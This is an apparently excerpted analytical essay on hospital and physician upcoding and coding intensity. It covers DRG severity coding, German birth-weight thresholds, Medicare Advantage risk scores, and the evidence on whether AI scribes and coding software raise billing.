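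Relabeling patients can lower the average length of stay at both the medium and high billing levels without changing anyone's stay. If hospitals start to bill the sickest medium-level patients at the high level, the medium level loses its longest stays, and the high level gains patients who go home sooner than its usual ones. The lower averages do not show whether the old label or the new one was right.

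The inspector general also found that 54 percent of stays at the highest level had reached it through a single diagnosis. Medicare paid $26.8 billion for these stays, about $10 billion more than it would have paid without that diagnosis. The difference measures how much payment depends on single entries. It doesn't measure how many entries are wrong, because many accurately coded patients would have only one major complication. The report recommended targeted reviews of the stays and hospitals most vulnerable to upcoding. HHS OIG notes that CMS did not agree to these reviews, though it accepted that someone still had to determine which changes in billing came from upcoding.

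*Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges* (Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues, 2024) went further by adjusting for patient characteristics. It covered almost 38 million hospital stays, under all kinds of insurance, in Florida, Kentucky, New York, Washington State and Wisconsin. The study used the 2011 stays to estimate how likely a given hospital was to assign the highest severity code to a patient of a given age, sex, prior health and length of stay. It then applied those 2011 estimates to later patients, resetting the baseline in 2016, when a new set of diagnosis codes was in use.

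Hospital stays coded at the highest level rose from 17.2 to 24.2 per 1,000 residents between 2011 and 2019, or 41 percent. The model predicted a rise to 19.4, or 13 percent, if coding habits had not changed. The remaining two-thirds of the growth would correspond to $14.6 billion in extra hospital payments nationwide in 2019, including $5.8 billion from private insurers and $4.6 billion from Medicare.

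Crespin and colleagues call their estimate an upper bound, since patients may have become sicker in ways that discharge data do not capture. But their method could also make the estimate too low. It measures prior health using diagnosis codes, so if hospitals were recording more of everything, the model would count some of the extra coding as worse health. The American Hospital Association objected that the data came from only five states and that several trends had probably contributed to the rise, Audacy reported.

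Price changes offer a cleaner test, because a patient's illness does not depend on what Medicare pays for it. The economist Leemore Dafny found that when Medicare recalibrated its DRGs in 1988, hospitals disproportionately moved patients into the codes that had become more lucrative. *Is it good to be too light?* (Reif, Wichert and Wuppermann, 2017) summarizes her 2005 study and reports that she found no change in treatment or deaths. This fits a drift in the records much better than a change in care.

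### Payment by the number of items documented

Doctors' own fees for office and emergency visits followed a different rule. Each visit had a level, usually one of five, and higher levels brought higher fees. Under guidelines that Medicare introduced in 1995 and revised in 1997, the level depended on the history the doctor took, the physical examination, and the difficulty of the medical decisions.

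The guidelines turned the history and the examination into counts. Part of the history was the review of systems, a set of questions about symptoms in up to 14 parts of the body, such as the heart, the skin and the digestive system. Under the 1995 version, a top-level emergency visit required a review of at least ten of these systems, an examination of at least eight organ systems, and highly complex decisions. A doctor who made a difficult decision after a short, focused examination could miss the top level because the examination covered only seven organ systems.

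The guidelines also let a doctor write out the important answers and cover the remaining systems with a phrase such as "all other systems negative". Electronic records made long lists nearly as easy, because a template could fill in a normal examination with a click. In terms of the five-hour model, an hour of this surface work earned many points.

In 2021, Medicare stopped using history and examination to set the billing level of an office visit. Doctors still had to do whatever the patient's problem called for, but the level now depended on either the difficulty of their decisions or the total time they spent that day. Medicare extended the change to emergency and hospital visits in 2023, though time cannot be used to set the level of an emergency visit. Some counting remains, because the new definition of a difficult decision includes how many tests the doctor ordered or reviewed.

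*Early Changes in Billing and Notes After Evaluation and Management Guideline Change* (Apathy, Hare and colleagues, 2022) compared office visits before and after the 2021 reform removed the billing reward for extra text. In this early evidence, visits shifted toward higher billing levels, but notes did not become meaningfully shorter and doctors did not spend meaningfully less time on records. The templates were still in place, and a few months may be too short for habits to change. The shift in levels is hard to interpret. Some doctors may already have been making complex decisions but losing the higher fee because they listed too few items, while others may have found the new rule easier to satisfy.

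### Watching what emergency doctors did

Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, compared emergency department notes written under the old billing rules with what observers saw and heard. The observers followed trainee doctors at two teaching hospitals between 2016 and 2018. The doctors knew they were being watched and recorded, but believed the study was about how they used their time. Of the 12 who took part, 3 withdrew over privacy when they learned the real purpose, leaving 9 doctors and 180 patient encounters.

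Of the 12 observers, two were senior emergency physicians and ten were undergraduates who had trained for the task and scored above 97 percent on a video test. They ticked off each examination step as it happened. One of the two physicians later listened to the audio and noted every symptom mentioned. When a symptom could belong to more than one body system, the researchers counted generously for the conversation and strictly for the note, which favored the doctors.

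The typical note documented a review of 14 systems, while the typical recording contained questions or remarks about 5. Overall, the audio supported 755 of 1,961 documented systems (38.5 percent). Much of the gap came from the shortcut phrase, which doctors used in 97 of 177 encounters and the researchers counted as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. Without it, the audio supported 54.2 percent.

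The researchers excluded physical examination entries such as "respirations unlabored", which a doctor can write without doing anything visible. Observers confirmed the examination of 760 (53.2 percent) of the 1,429 body systems whose entries did imply a visible action.

An entry that no observer confirmed may still be true. Doctors sometimes went back to a patient without an observer. A student observer may also miss an examination step that a physician would recognize, especially if the doctor does it while talking. The study used the final note, which a senior doctor had also signed and could edit, so some entries may reflect that doctor's own examination. The billing rules also let patients answer the review of systems on a form, and those answers would not appear on an audio recording. Even a confirmed entry could be inaccurate, because observers confirmed only that the doctor had examined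 a system, not that the finding was right.

The unconfirmed entries were not spread evenly, however. The table shows how many documented examinations went unconfirmed for patients with different complaints.

| Reason for visit | Ear, nose and throat exam | Heart and lung exam | Abdominal, genital or urinary exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose or throat problem | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
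| Abdominal, genital or urinary problem | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

Observers confirmed all eight throat and ear examinations in patients who came in with throat and ear problems, so they could apparently see these examinations when they happened. But in patients with abdominal problems, they failed to confirm 27 of 33 such examinations. Even with these small numbers, missed observations alone are unlikely to explain so large a difference. A more natural explanation is that doctors examined what was relevant to the patient's problem and used a template to record the rest as normal.

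That would limit the harm, since a normal eardrum does not affect how doctors treat abdominal pain. But the next reader cannot tell which lines came from the patient and which from the template, and 4 of the 38 heart and lung examinations in patients with chest pain or breathlessness were also unconfirmed.

The study cannot show that payment caused the mismatch, because the researchers did not collect the billing levels and had no comparison group of doctors whose pay did not depend on counting. They chose two hospitals partly to see whether local billing pressure mattered, and each doctor behaved much the same at both. All nine doctors came from one training program, so the percentages may not apply to other emergency doctors. Berdahl and colleagues still recommended that insurers stop rewarding long lists, partly because they expected few hospitals to allow a larger study.

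### Birth weights just below the line

Recording a newborn's weight takes much less judgment than diagnosing respiratory failure. Germany began paying for newborn care by DRG in 2003, and the payment rises each time birth weight falls below one of eight thresholds between 2,500 and 600 grams. In one example from Reif and colleagues, a hospital in the state of Hesse in 2010 would have received €26,052 for a baby of 1,004 grams and €46,042 for the same baby at 999 grams.

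*What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology?* (Jürges and Köberlein, 2015) examined recorded birth weights for all German births from 1996 to 2010. True weights should vary smoothly, with about as many babies just above 1,500 grams as just below. After 2003, the records showed too few babies just above the payment thresholds and too many just below. There was no such change around weights that did not affect payment. The researchers estimate that hospitals shifted the recorded weights of about 12,000 babies below a threshold by 2010 and received nearly €115 million for doing so, or roughly €9,600 per baby.

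A small surplus of recorded birth weights just below 1,000 and 1,500 grams already existed before 2003, so payment was not the only reason for understating a weight. But understating was more common at thresholds worth more money, and in hospitals that later treated the baby and so collected the payment. Neither pattern has an obvious medical explanation.

The doctor or midwife records a false birth weight in the chart, and the coder bills from it correctly, so an auditor who compares the bill with the chart finds nothing wrong. Weighing the baby again would not show whether the recorded weight was false, because newborns lose around a tenth of their weight in the first few days. The evidence is in the totals, so nobody can say which babies' weights were falsified.

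Professional conscience limited the misreporting, but it also helped staff justify it. Staff did not shift every baby they could have. They were less likely to shift babies with little chance of surviving, and the hospital gained nothing in such cases, since the fee for a baby who dies within the first days is a flat €3,037 whatever the weight. They were more likely to shift babies who would probably need long and expensive care. Someone who cared only about revenue would ignore those costs, because they would arise whatever weight was recorded. Jürges and Köberlein suggest that staff found it easier to misstate a weight when the higher payment seemed to match the care the baby needed. A baby just above a threshold often costs more than its fee, so staff may have felt that the false number corrected an unfair price.

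Reif and colleagues studied whether the babies benefited from the extra money, which apparently changed their recorded weights but not their care. In German hospital data for 2005 to 2011, babies with recorded weights just below most thresholds stayed longer, had more procedures and died less often than babies just above. At six of the eight thresholds, this advantage disappeared or reversed when the researchers adjusted for health at birth and differences between hospitals, and left out babies who died on the first day. They attribute the advantage that remained at 2,000 and 2,500 grams to selective recording that they could not fully adjust for. The false weights could also have misled any researcher who compared babies on either side of a threshold and assumed that they were alike.

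Japan has a similar problem under a different rule. Its hospitals can claim more days of newborn intensive care for lighter babies, and Jürges and Köberlein cite evidence of manipulated birth weights there at 1,000 and 1,500 grams.

### Private Medicare plans

More than half of eligible Medicare patients now belong to Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer to cover them. The insurer receives a set amount per person, multiplied by a risk score that rises with the diagnoses on file. Traditional Medicare pays most doctors for the services they provide, so they gain little by listing every condition a patient has.

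Insurers find more diagnoses by sending enrollees for health risk assessments, often with a reward for completing one, and by searching old medical records for conditions that the doctor did not report. KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* finds that these searches raised payments for one in six enrollees. Some insurers now use AI tools for the searches.

Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, looked at whole local markets to test whether private plans have higher scores because they record more or because sicker people choose them. If the plans attract sicker people but record them in the same way as traditional Medicare, the average score for everyone on Medicare in the area stays the same when people switch insurers. If the plans record more, the average rises as they gain members. The average did rise, by enough to imply that a person's score is 6 to 16 percent higher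 in a private plan than it would be in traditional Medicare.

MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) gives the newest official estimate, which puts private plans' risk scores in 2026 about 10 percent above those of similar people in traditional Medicare. The gap was 14 percent in 2024 and has shrunk mainly because Medicare has phased in a new scoring formula that leaves less room for coding differences. Medicare also cuts every private plan's scores by 5.9 percent to allow for heavier coding. After that cut, the scores are still roughly 4 percent too high (1.10 × 0.941 ≈ 1.035), at a cost of $22 billion in 2026. MedPAC attributes another $57 billion to a separate problem, the tendency of people who cost less than their scores predict to join private plans.

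The size of the coding gap is in dispute. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, an industry group, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts it at only 1.5 to 2 percent. A weakness of MedPAC's method is that it compares people with similar demographics and, as MedPAC (2026) acknowledges, attributes any higher score in private plans to heavier coding, not worse health. Geruso and Layton also found a substantial gap without relying on that assumption, though for earlier years and an older formula.

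### How much of the rise is correction?

Hospitals and insurers can reply that the old records were incomplete. A doctor who treats a patient's heart failure may never write down which type it is, and a coder then has to use a vague code that pays less. When payment starts to depend on that detail, doctors record it, and the record becomes more accurate.

There is good reason to believe that more complete records explain part of the rise in recorded illness. MedPAC says that doctors in traditional Medicare may not report every condition, and it lists both more complete documentation and fraud among the causes of higher private-plan scores. Crespin and colleagues found that one code for worsening heart failure went from 2.7 percent of heart failure stays in 2016 to 20.6 percent in 2019. Official guidance issued for 2017 had explained how to use such codes. The increase was far too fast to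 reflect a change in the disease, but doctors may have been describing the same illness more precisely.

Payment can also get a fact recorded that would otherwise go missing. *Meaningless Use* (Guilherme, Iyeke and colleagues, 2023) examined an employment field that emergency staff at a New York hospital had to fill in before they could admit a patient. Staff entered "N/A" for 92 of 100 patients, mostly because they thought the question was irrelevant to the visit. Registration clerks at the same hospital asked patients the same question as part of a process tied to payment, and they recorded the answers so consistently that the researchers treated the clerks' data as correct.

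It is unclear how much of the growth in hospital coding is fraudulent. Crespin and colleagues cite an estimate that Medicare's audits detected about $650 million a year in fraudulent hospital upcoding between 2010 and 2019, and infer that fraud accounts for a minority of the total. But these audits compare the bill with the chart. They can catch a coder who adds a diagnosis the doctor never wrote, but would miss false information the doctor put in the chart, as happened for years with German birth weights. The $650 million is therefore better read as a minimum.

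Even truthful coding can lead to overpayment, because Medicare sets its prices from incomplete records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 people have a condition that raises their yearly cost from $9,000 to $18,000, and that traditional Medicare records it for only 100 of them. The 900 people without a recorded diagnosis include 100 who have the condition, so they cost $10,000 each on average. Medicare therefore pays $10,000 for a person without the diagnosis and $18,000 for a person with it. Applied to traditional Medicare's own records, these rates add up to the true cost of $10.8 million.

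Now a private plan takes on the same 1,000 people and correctly records all 200. It receives 800 × $10,000 plus 200 × $18,000, which is $11.6 million. Medicare has overpaid by $800,000 even though every diagnosis is true.

The 5.9 percent cut is meant to recover such overpayments, but it applies equally to all plans, even though they differ widely in how much extra coding they do. MedPAC estimates that eight insurers had scores more than 20 percent above traditional Medicare's in 2024. In the same year, 16 percent of enrollees were in plans whose extra coding was smaller than the cut. Those plans lost money because they recorded less than their competitors, which gives them a reason to look for more diagnoses.

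## AI software that drafts and codes medical notes

Under the older billing systems, a doctor who wanted a note to support a higher payment had to know the payment rule and type the right words. Hospitals can now buy software that drafts the note from a recording and software that searches the patient's chart for diagnoses to bill. The rule still determines the payment for each diagnosis, but the doctor no longer needs to know the rule.

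### From the conversation to the claim

Software called an ambient scribe drafts the note from a recording of the visit, and the doctor edits and signs it. Coding software then reads the note together with lab results and the list of the patient's known problems, and proposes diagnoses or codes. In most hospitals a human coder chooses the final codes, but some are trying autonomous coding, in which the software assigns them itself. The claim then goes to the insurer, whose software checks it.

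In an invented case, a woman loses more blood than usual while giving birth. The next day a test shows a low level of hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood.

| Step | What happens | Who decides what the record says |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The doctor tells the woman that her blood count is low and that she should take iron | Nobody yet |
| Draft | The scribe writes "low blood count after delivery, start iron" | The doctor, who can edit the draft before signing it |
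| Chart search | Coding software finds the test result and the blood loss, and asks whether she has acute posthemorrhagic anemia | The doctor, who can agree, disagree or ignore the question |
| Coding | The code for that anemia goes on the claim | A coder, or nobody if the hospital has automated this step |
| Insurer's review | Software accepts the claim, lowers the payment or flags the claim for an audit | Sometimes a person at the insurer, perhaps only after an appeal |

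Acute posthemorrhagic anemia is a shortage of red blood cells after bleeding. It counts as a complication, so recording it can move the stay to a DRG that pays more. The woman may well have it, but a coder cannot bill "low blood count" as a diagnosis.

A doctor's control depends on how carefully they read the draft and the question. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, recommend that hospitals switch off any setting that accepts suggestions automatically and make doctors review each diagnosis. Vanessa Moldovan, who works for Magical, a maker of AI software for health-care administration, worries that a suggested diagnosis can become part of a patient's medical record. "I think we're in danger of trusting it too much," she told CNBC, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026).

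AI scribes could also make notes more accurate. Berdahl and colleagues found long reviews of symptoms in notes but not on the recordings, and a scribe that included only what was said aloud would have left them out. But it would also leave out the findings of a silent physical examination, so the doctor has to describe them aloud or add them afterward, perhaps from the same template as before.

### Prompts about missing diagnoses

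Hospital record systems reminded doctors to add diagnoses long before generative AI. BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee's *Why AI in medical billing matters for health care costs* describes newer software that can also read the free text in clinical notes and suggest further diagnoses to the doctor or the coder. The company, an insurer that pays claims based on such diagnoses, complains that its costs for one blood problem in new mothers rose by more than $2.6 million between 2021 and 2024 while treatment stayed about the same.

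These prompts let the payment rule influence what doctors write, because the software looks for diagnoses that raise payment under the rule. A doctor who never learned which conditions count as complications is now asked about them. In terms of the five-hour model, the writer no longer has to guess which words earn points, and adding them takes seconds. A prompt may remind a tired doctor of a condition the patient really has, but agreeing to it is also quicker than checking whether the patient has it.

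Software that looks only for missing diagnoses can make a hospital's totals less accurate, even if every diagnosis it adds is true. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients have a complication. The records also show 300, but 100 of those entries are wrong, and 100 patients who do have the complication are missing. If the software adds the missing 100 and nobody looks for the wrong entries, the records will show 400, which is a third too high. A hospital could also have its software challenge unsupported diagnoses, but it would lose money on many of those it removed.

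*An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, a study of how clinicians discuss AI note-writing tools, found that many valued the tools less for speed than for complete notes, help with coding, and wording that meets payment and compliance rules.

Vendors advertise the extra revenue. Dai and colleagues, who are academics, cite a funding announcement in which the scribe company Ambience Healthcare highlighted how its product improves billing performance. They also cite figures from Riverside Health in Virginia, published by its scribe vendor, Abridge. Billing for doctors' work rose by 11 percent, and the number of diagnoses recorded per visit that raise risk scores rose by 14 percent. At Texas Oncology, doctors using scribes documented an average of 4.1 diagnoses per visit, up from 3.0. Vendors and their customers have a reason to publicize such numbers. Dai and colleagues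 add that the increases need not be upcoding, because busy doctors often leave out long-standing conditions or describe them too vaguely for a coder.

### What scribes did to billing for office visits

The best comparison of doctors with and without scribes comes from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.2 million outpatient visits between January 2023 and April 2025. UCSF's health system offered scribes to its physicians without requiring them to see more patients. The study compared the change in billing among the 698 physicians who adopted a scribe with the change among 867 who did not. Billing trends in the two groups were similar before adoption, which makes the comparison more credible.

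They measured billing in relative value units (RVUs), the units that Medicare uses to price doctors' services. In 2025 each was worth about $32.

| Measure | Change among adopters, compared with non-adopters |
|---|---|
| RVUs per visit | 0.04 more |
| RVUs per week | 1.81 more (5.8 percent) |
| Visits per week | 0.80 more (2.8 percent) |
| Share of claims that insurers denied | No difference |

About half of the weekly increase came from seeing more patients, and the rest from billing slightly more for each visit. The total increase was worth $3,044 per physician per year at Medicare rates, less than a quarter of the $13,000 that one scribe vendor claims its product brings in per clinician.

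Holmgren and colleagues could not tell whether the extra billing per visit reflected more services, more accurate coding or upcoding. The physicians also chose whether to use a scribe, and some may have adopted one just as they were planning to take on more work.

The result for denials does not show that the notes were accurate, because the study did not compare them with the visits. An insurer usually denies a claim because something fails its rules, and a fuller note may pass those rules whether or not it is accurate. UCSF nevertheless announced that revenue had risen without any loss in the quality of documentation, and Becker's *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs* quotes an editorial by Stanford authors saying that scribes had not compromised "billing integrity". Both claims are more confident than the result justifies. UCSF also has a financial interest, since it buys the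 scribes and bills for the visits, although its own researchers asked for further work to rule out upcoding.

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* covers more places but has a weaker design. The company, which sells data and analysis to health-care organizations, chose six large health systems that had publicly announced they were using AI scribes. It measured how often those systems billed office visits at the two highest of the five levels.

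| Health system | New patients, 2018 | New patients, 2024 | Established patients, 2018 | Established patients, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51.3% | 64.8% | 59.8% | 67.2% |
| B | 42.9% | 57.6% | 40.9% | 52.7% |
| C | 60.5% | 80.0% | 65.3% | 72.9% |
| D | 44.5% | 63.7% | 50.4% | 60.2% |
| E | 47.5% | 67.0% | 56.6% | 64.6% |
| F | 43.7% | 60.2% | 47.8% | 57.7% |

These increases are large, but scribes spread quickly only in the last few years of the period, and Medicare changed how it sets visit levels in 2021. Trilliant Health also did not compare the six systems with others that had no scribes. Its earlier research allows a rough comparison for established patients: across physician offices generally, the share of visits billed at the second-highest level alone rose from 38.5 to 45.0 percent between 2018 and 2023. The six systems' increases of 7 to 12 percentage points are not clearly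 unusual given that trend, since they cover the top two levels and a slightly longer period.

High-level billing kept rising after the rule change, so the change may not explain the whole increase. Between 2021 and 2024, the share of established patients' visits billed at a high level rose in every category of diagnosis. The increases ranged from 1.9 percentage points for ear conditions to 16.3 for a broad category that includes checkups. But doctors may have needed several years to adapt to the new rule, and the study cannot separate slow adaptation from the effect of scribes.

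Trilliant Health considers fraud unlikely because it would require some kind of conspiracy among vendors or among doctors at unrelated organizations. That is a reasonable argument against coordinated fraud, but records can drift without coordination. German hospitals did not need to consult one another to understate birth weights, because they all faced the same thresholds. Similarly, a tool that looks for support for higher codes can push billing upward in six systems at once, even if everyone who uses it is honest.

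### Postpartum anemia at fast-rising hospitals

The most detailed evidence on hospital stays comes from Blue Health Intelligence, which has a clear interest in lower payments because it analyzes data for the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), whose member insurers pay the hospitals. Its study, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), covers hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025. Among the kinds of stay that have more than one severity level, it counts those that hospitals coded as having a complication.

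This share rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent at the 10 percent of hospitals where it grew fastest, and from 51.2 to 55.4 percent at the others.

To estimate the cost of heavier coding, the researchers calculated what insurers would have paid in 2024–2025 if the mix of complex and simple stays had stayed the same as in 2022–2023. They concluded that heavier coding caused about a fifth of the 9 percent rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024. This method removes the effect of higher prices, but it counts any real increase in illness as coding, so the estimate is probably too high if patients became sicker.

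The study's main example is acute posthemorrhagic anemia after childbirth. The researchers selected hospitals where the share of maternity stays coded with this diagnosis had grown by at least 30 percent, and checked whether blood transfusions had also increased.

| Hospitals | Anemia code, spring 2022 | Anemia code, early 2025 | Transfusion, spring 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
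| Fast-rising | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Others | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Wennberg and colleagues estimate that this one diagnosis added $22 million in spending over the study period. BCBSA estimates that more aggressive coding with AI could cost about $663 million nationally for hospital stays and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care.

One Blue Cross insurer also audited maternity cases at a hospital system among the most extreme in the country, which had recorded the anemia in 2.9 percent of maternity stays in 2022 and 23.5 percent in 2024. The insurer, working with its own obstetrician, found that fewer than 20 percent of the audited cases met clinical criteria for the diagnosis.

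### How far the anemia figures go

The researchers selected the fast-rising hospitals by their growth, so that group was bound to show it. Some may have qualified partly by chance. A hospital needed only a little over 250 maternity stays to be included. If those were spread over three years, a hospital at that minimum had about 21 per quarter, and one extra case would raise its quarterly rate by almost 5 percentage points.

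The total for all hospitals avoids this problem. The share of maternity stays with the anemia code rose from 6.8 percent at the start to 9.3 percent at the end, while the share with a transfusion rose from 1.0 to 1.1 percent. So coding did rise, but by much less than in the selected group.

Transfusions are an imperfect check on the diagnosis, because doctors often treat milder anemia with iron. Even at the other hospitals in early 2025, 8.2 percent of maternity stays had the code and only 1.1 percent included a transfusion, so at most about one in seven women with the diagnosis received a transfusion. A hospital that started recording mild anemia correctly would therefore report many more cases with few extra transfusions.

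The fast-rising hospitals also started at about half the others' rate, so they may have been catching up. Their transfusion rate rose by half, from 0.8 to 1.2 percent, although Wennberg and colleagues describe it as flat. In early 2025 the other hospitals recorded about 7.5 anemia cases for every transfusion (8.2 ÷ 1.1). At that ratio, a transfusion rate of 1.2 percent would correspond to an anemia rate of about 9 percent.

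Catching up could thus explain a rise from 4 to about 9 percent, but not the further rise to 12.3. Even that further rise might reflect real cases if the other hospitals still miss many mild ones. Anyone training a model on these codes would have the same difficulty telling which hospitals had recorded the condition correctly.

The audit is stronger evidence of wrong coding, because it compared diagnoses with clinical criteria. But it covers a single outlier and comes from an insurer that stood to save money, and the study does not give the number of cases or the criteria. If the audited cases were typical of that hospital system, fewer than 4.7 percent of its maternity patients met the criteria in 2024 (a fifth of 23.5 percent), compared with the 2.9 percent it had coded in 2022. The old records may have missed some real cases, but on these figures most of the added diagnoses were unsupported.

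Evidence that AI caused the rise is much weaker. The researchers did not measure which hospitals used AI tools. They relied on surveys and on press releases from vendors and hospitals, which show that use was spreading during the period. But at the hospitals with the fastest growth in complex coding, the share had already reached 54.2 percent by the end of 2023. More than half of the rise therefore came before what the study describes as significant AI adoption. Older coding software or a campaign to improve documentation could have started the rise, and AI may have added to it later.

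### The September follow-up

BCBSA published a second analysis in September 2026. *AI Battle Between Insurers and Hospitals Jacked Up Patient Prices* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the share of hospital stays billed as medically complex rose from 37 percent at the start of 2023 to 40 percent at the end of 2025. *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026) reports that more complex billing cost Blue Cross companies an extra $942 million in 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of this. These companies cover more than 100 million people, so the extra cost was less than $5 per person per year.

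Among patients who had major bowel surgery, hospitals recorded 55 percent more partial intestinal blockages and 33 percent more cases of excess acid in the body. They also diagnosed more anemia without giving more transfusions. BCBSA says a single lab value can be enough to suggest some secondary diagnoses, which makes those diagnoses easy for software to find.

This explains how AI could raise coding intensity quickly, but the analysis does not show that any particular diagnosis was wrong. BCBSA's Luke Chalker, who co-wrote the analysis, told CNBC that several factors contribute to coding intensity. Razia Hashmi, BCBSA's vice president of clinical affairs, allowed for "an element of correct coding" but thought technology-assisted upcoding was more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

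Other insurers have made similar complaints. *Payers Blame Aggressive Coding as the AI War Escalates* (Gale, 2025) reports that Elevance Health and Centene told investors that providers' aggressive coding was hurting their results. In a survey described by AJMC (2026), actuaries at 27 health plans ranked AI tools that increase providers' revenue as the main cause of rising costs for 2027. Insurers pay the bills and have to justify higher premiums, so their opinions add little to the claims data.

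### What hospitals and vendors reply

The American Hospital Association (AHA), which represents hospitals and so has the opposite interest, attributes the trend mainly to sicker patients. Its *Fact Sheet* (August 2026) cites an aging population, more chronic disease, and a shift of simpler cases to outpatient care, which leaves hospitals with the harder ones. As evidence, it cites a rise of about 5 percent between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are.

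The case-mix index is normally the average DRG weight of a hospital's patients. Heavier coding and sicker patients both raise it, so it can't distinguish between them. The shift to outpatient care could explain part of the general rise in complex stays, but neither it nor an aging population explains why coded anemia tripled in three years among women giving birth at some hospitals and hardly changed at others.

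The AHA also says that hospitals have legal and ethical duties to code correctly, and that people still check what the software proposes. But it has acknowledged that the tools can make mistakes. In a March letter to Medicare's administrator, AHA (2026) recommended that vendors test AI coding tools to reduce the risk of hallucinations, or statements the software makes up.

The companies that sell the tools argue instead that their software corrects years of under-documentation and that the billing system itself is the problem (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). A provider expert made a similar argument to HFMA (2026), the professional association for hospital finance staff. Vendors profit from more coding, but Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, partly agrees with them. Whaley told CNBC that many of the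 added diagnoses are legitimate ones that hospitals had previously missed. Others, in Whaley's view, raise the payment without affecting the patient's care.

A slightly abnormal lab value may fall into that second group, because the diagnosis can be true and raise the insurer's payment without changing the patient's care. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a nonprofit that evaluates health technology, therefore warns in *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026) that faster coding would push up spending "even if accurate". A 2025 PHTI report found that scribes eased burnout among clinicians but that their financial effect was unclear.

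Medicare's administrator, Mehmet Oz, also expects AI to raise spending at first. In September 2026 he said it would "turbocharge" medical billing but bring savings later, according to Hughes (2026), in *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*.

### Automatic downcoding

Insurers have responded with their own software. Some now downcode claims, which means they pay at a lower level than the doctor billed. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 Cigna began lowering many claims for the two highest visit levels by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one. Aetna Better Health has applied similar reviews.

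The AHA objects that such programs often cut payments without anyone reading the medical record. Doctors then have to appeal, and the association says that insurers often reverse their decisions. These reversals suggest that some of the cuts are wrong, but doctors probably appeal the cases they expect to win, so the reversals are weak evidence about cuts that doctors don't appeal. Chalker told CNBC that a qualified clinician always reviews clinical denials at Blue Cross companies, but this may not apply to reduced payments.

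Many appeals aren't worth making. Suppose an insurer lowers a visit by one level and pays the practice $30 less, which is within the $10 to $40 that Trilliant Health gives as the typical difference between levels. If an appeal takes $20 worth of staff time and succeeds 60 percent of the time, it recovers $18 on average, so the practice loses money by appealing. An accurate claim then stays underpaid, even though the practice would probably have won.

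It is easier to prevent an insurer's payment cut when writing the note than to reverse it later. A doctor who keeps a patient on the same dose may have spent ten minutes weighing the risk to the patient's kidneys. "Continue same dose" used to be enough for a colleague who knew the case, but an insurer's reviewer needs to see the alternatives and the reason for the choice. Writing these down can also help the next doctor. But once everyone learns which sentences protect a claim, an AI scribe can easily add them to notes for routine visits, which makes them less informative.

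If the insurer's software checks only the claim, a better note helps only on appeal. The codes alone must then justify the payment, so a measure meant to restrain coding could encourage doctors to list more diagnoses.

As in Hardt and colleagues' school example, padding also burdens honest writers, who must write more once insurers expect it. Dai and colleagues expect small practices and clinics for poorer patients to suffer most, because they are slower to buy and adjust the software. By the time they do, insurers may already have lowered payment rates to offset everyone else's gains.

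The AHA also accuses some insurers of describing their members as sicker when Medicare pays the insurers according to risk, and as healthier when hospitals send the bill. The accusation has some merit, given how heavily private Medicare plans code, but the hospitals' codes could still be wrong. Whaley calls the result an "administrative arms race", in which both sides buy expensive software that does nothing for patients.

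## AI scores for the quality of clinical notes

Hospitals also grade notes for reasons other than payment. At NYU Langone, the scores go to the hospital's leaders and to individual doctors as feedback. In *AI in Healthcare*, a talk on the hospital's AI work, Aphinyanaphongs (2026) puts the volume at about 5,400 notes a day and estimates that doctors would need around 10,000 hours a year to fill the dashboard themselves. That would allow only 18 seconds per note if they read every one, so the automated scoring may save much more time than that.

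### What the five criteria ask

The talk also gives the question behind each of the 5 Cs. The last column below lists something a grader cannot learn from the note alone.

| Criterion | What a good note does | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Contains an appropriate history, physical examination and plan | Whether the doctor did the examination |
| Conciseness | Contains only pertinent information | Whether the doctor left out something pertinent |
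| Contingency planning | States which milestone would change treatment or let the patient go home | Whether the team is working to that plan |
| Clinical assessment | Gives a differential diagnosis, or commits to a clear diagnosis and describes how the patient is doing | Whether the diagnosis is right |
| Correctness | Is internally consistent and free of critical deficiencies | Whether the consistent account is true |

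A "correctness" score based only on the note can measure whether its parts agree with each other, but not whether they match the patient. Suppose a patient's left leg is swollen. If the doctor writes "left" in the examination and "right" in the plan, software can find the contradiction. If the doctor writes "right" in both places, the note is consistent but wrong, and the software can't detect the error.

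Similarly, a doctor can meet the criterion for clinical assessment by committing firmly to a diagnosis and describing the patient's progress, even if the diagnosis is wrong.

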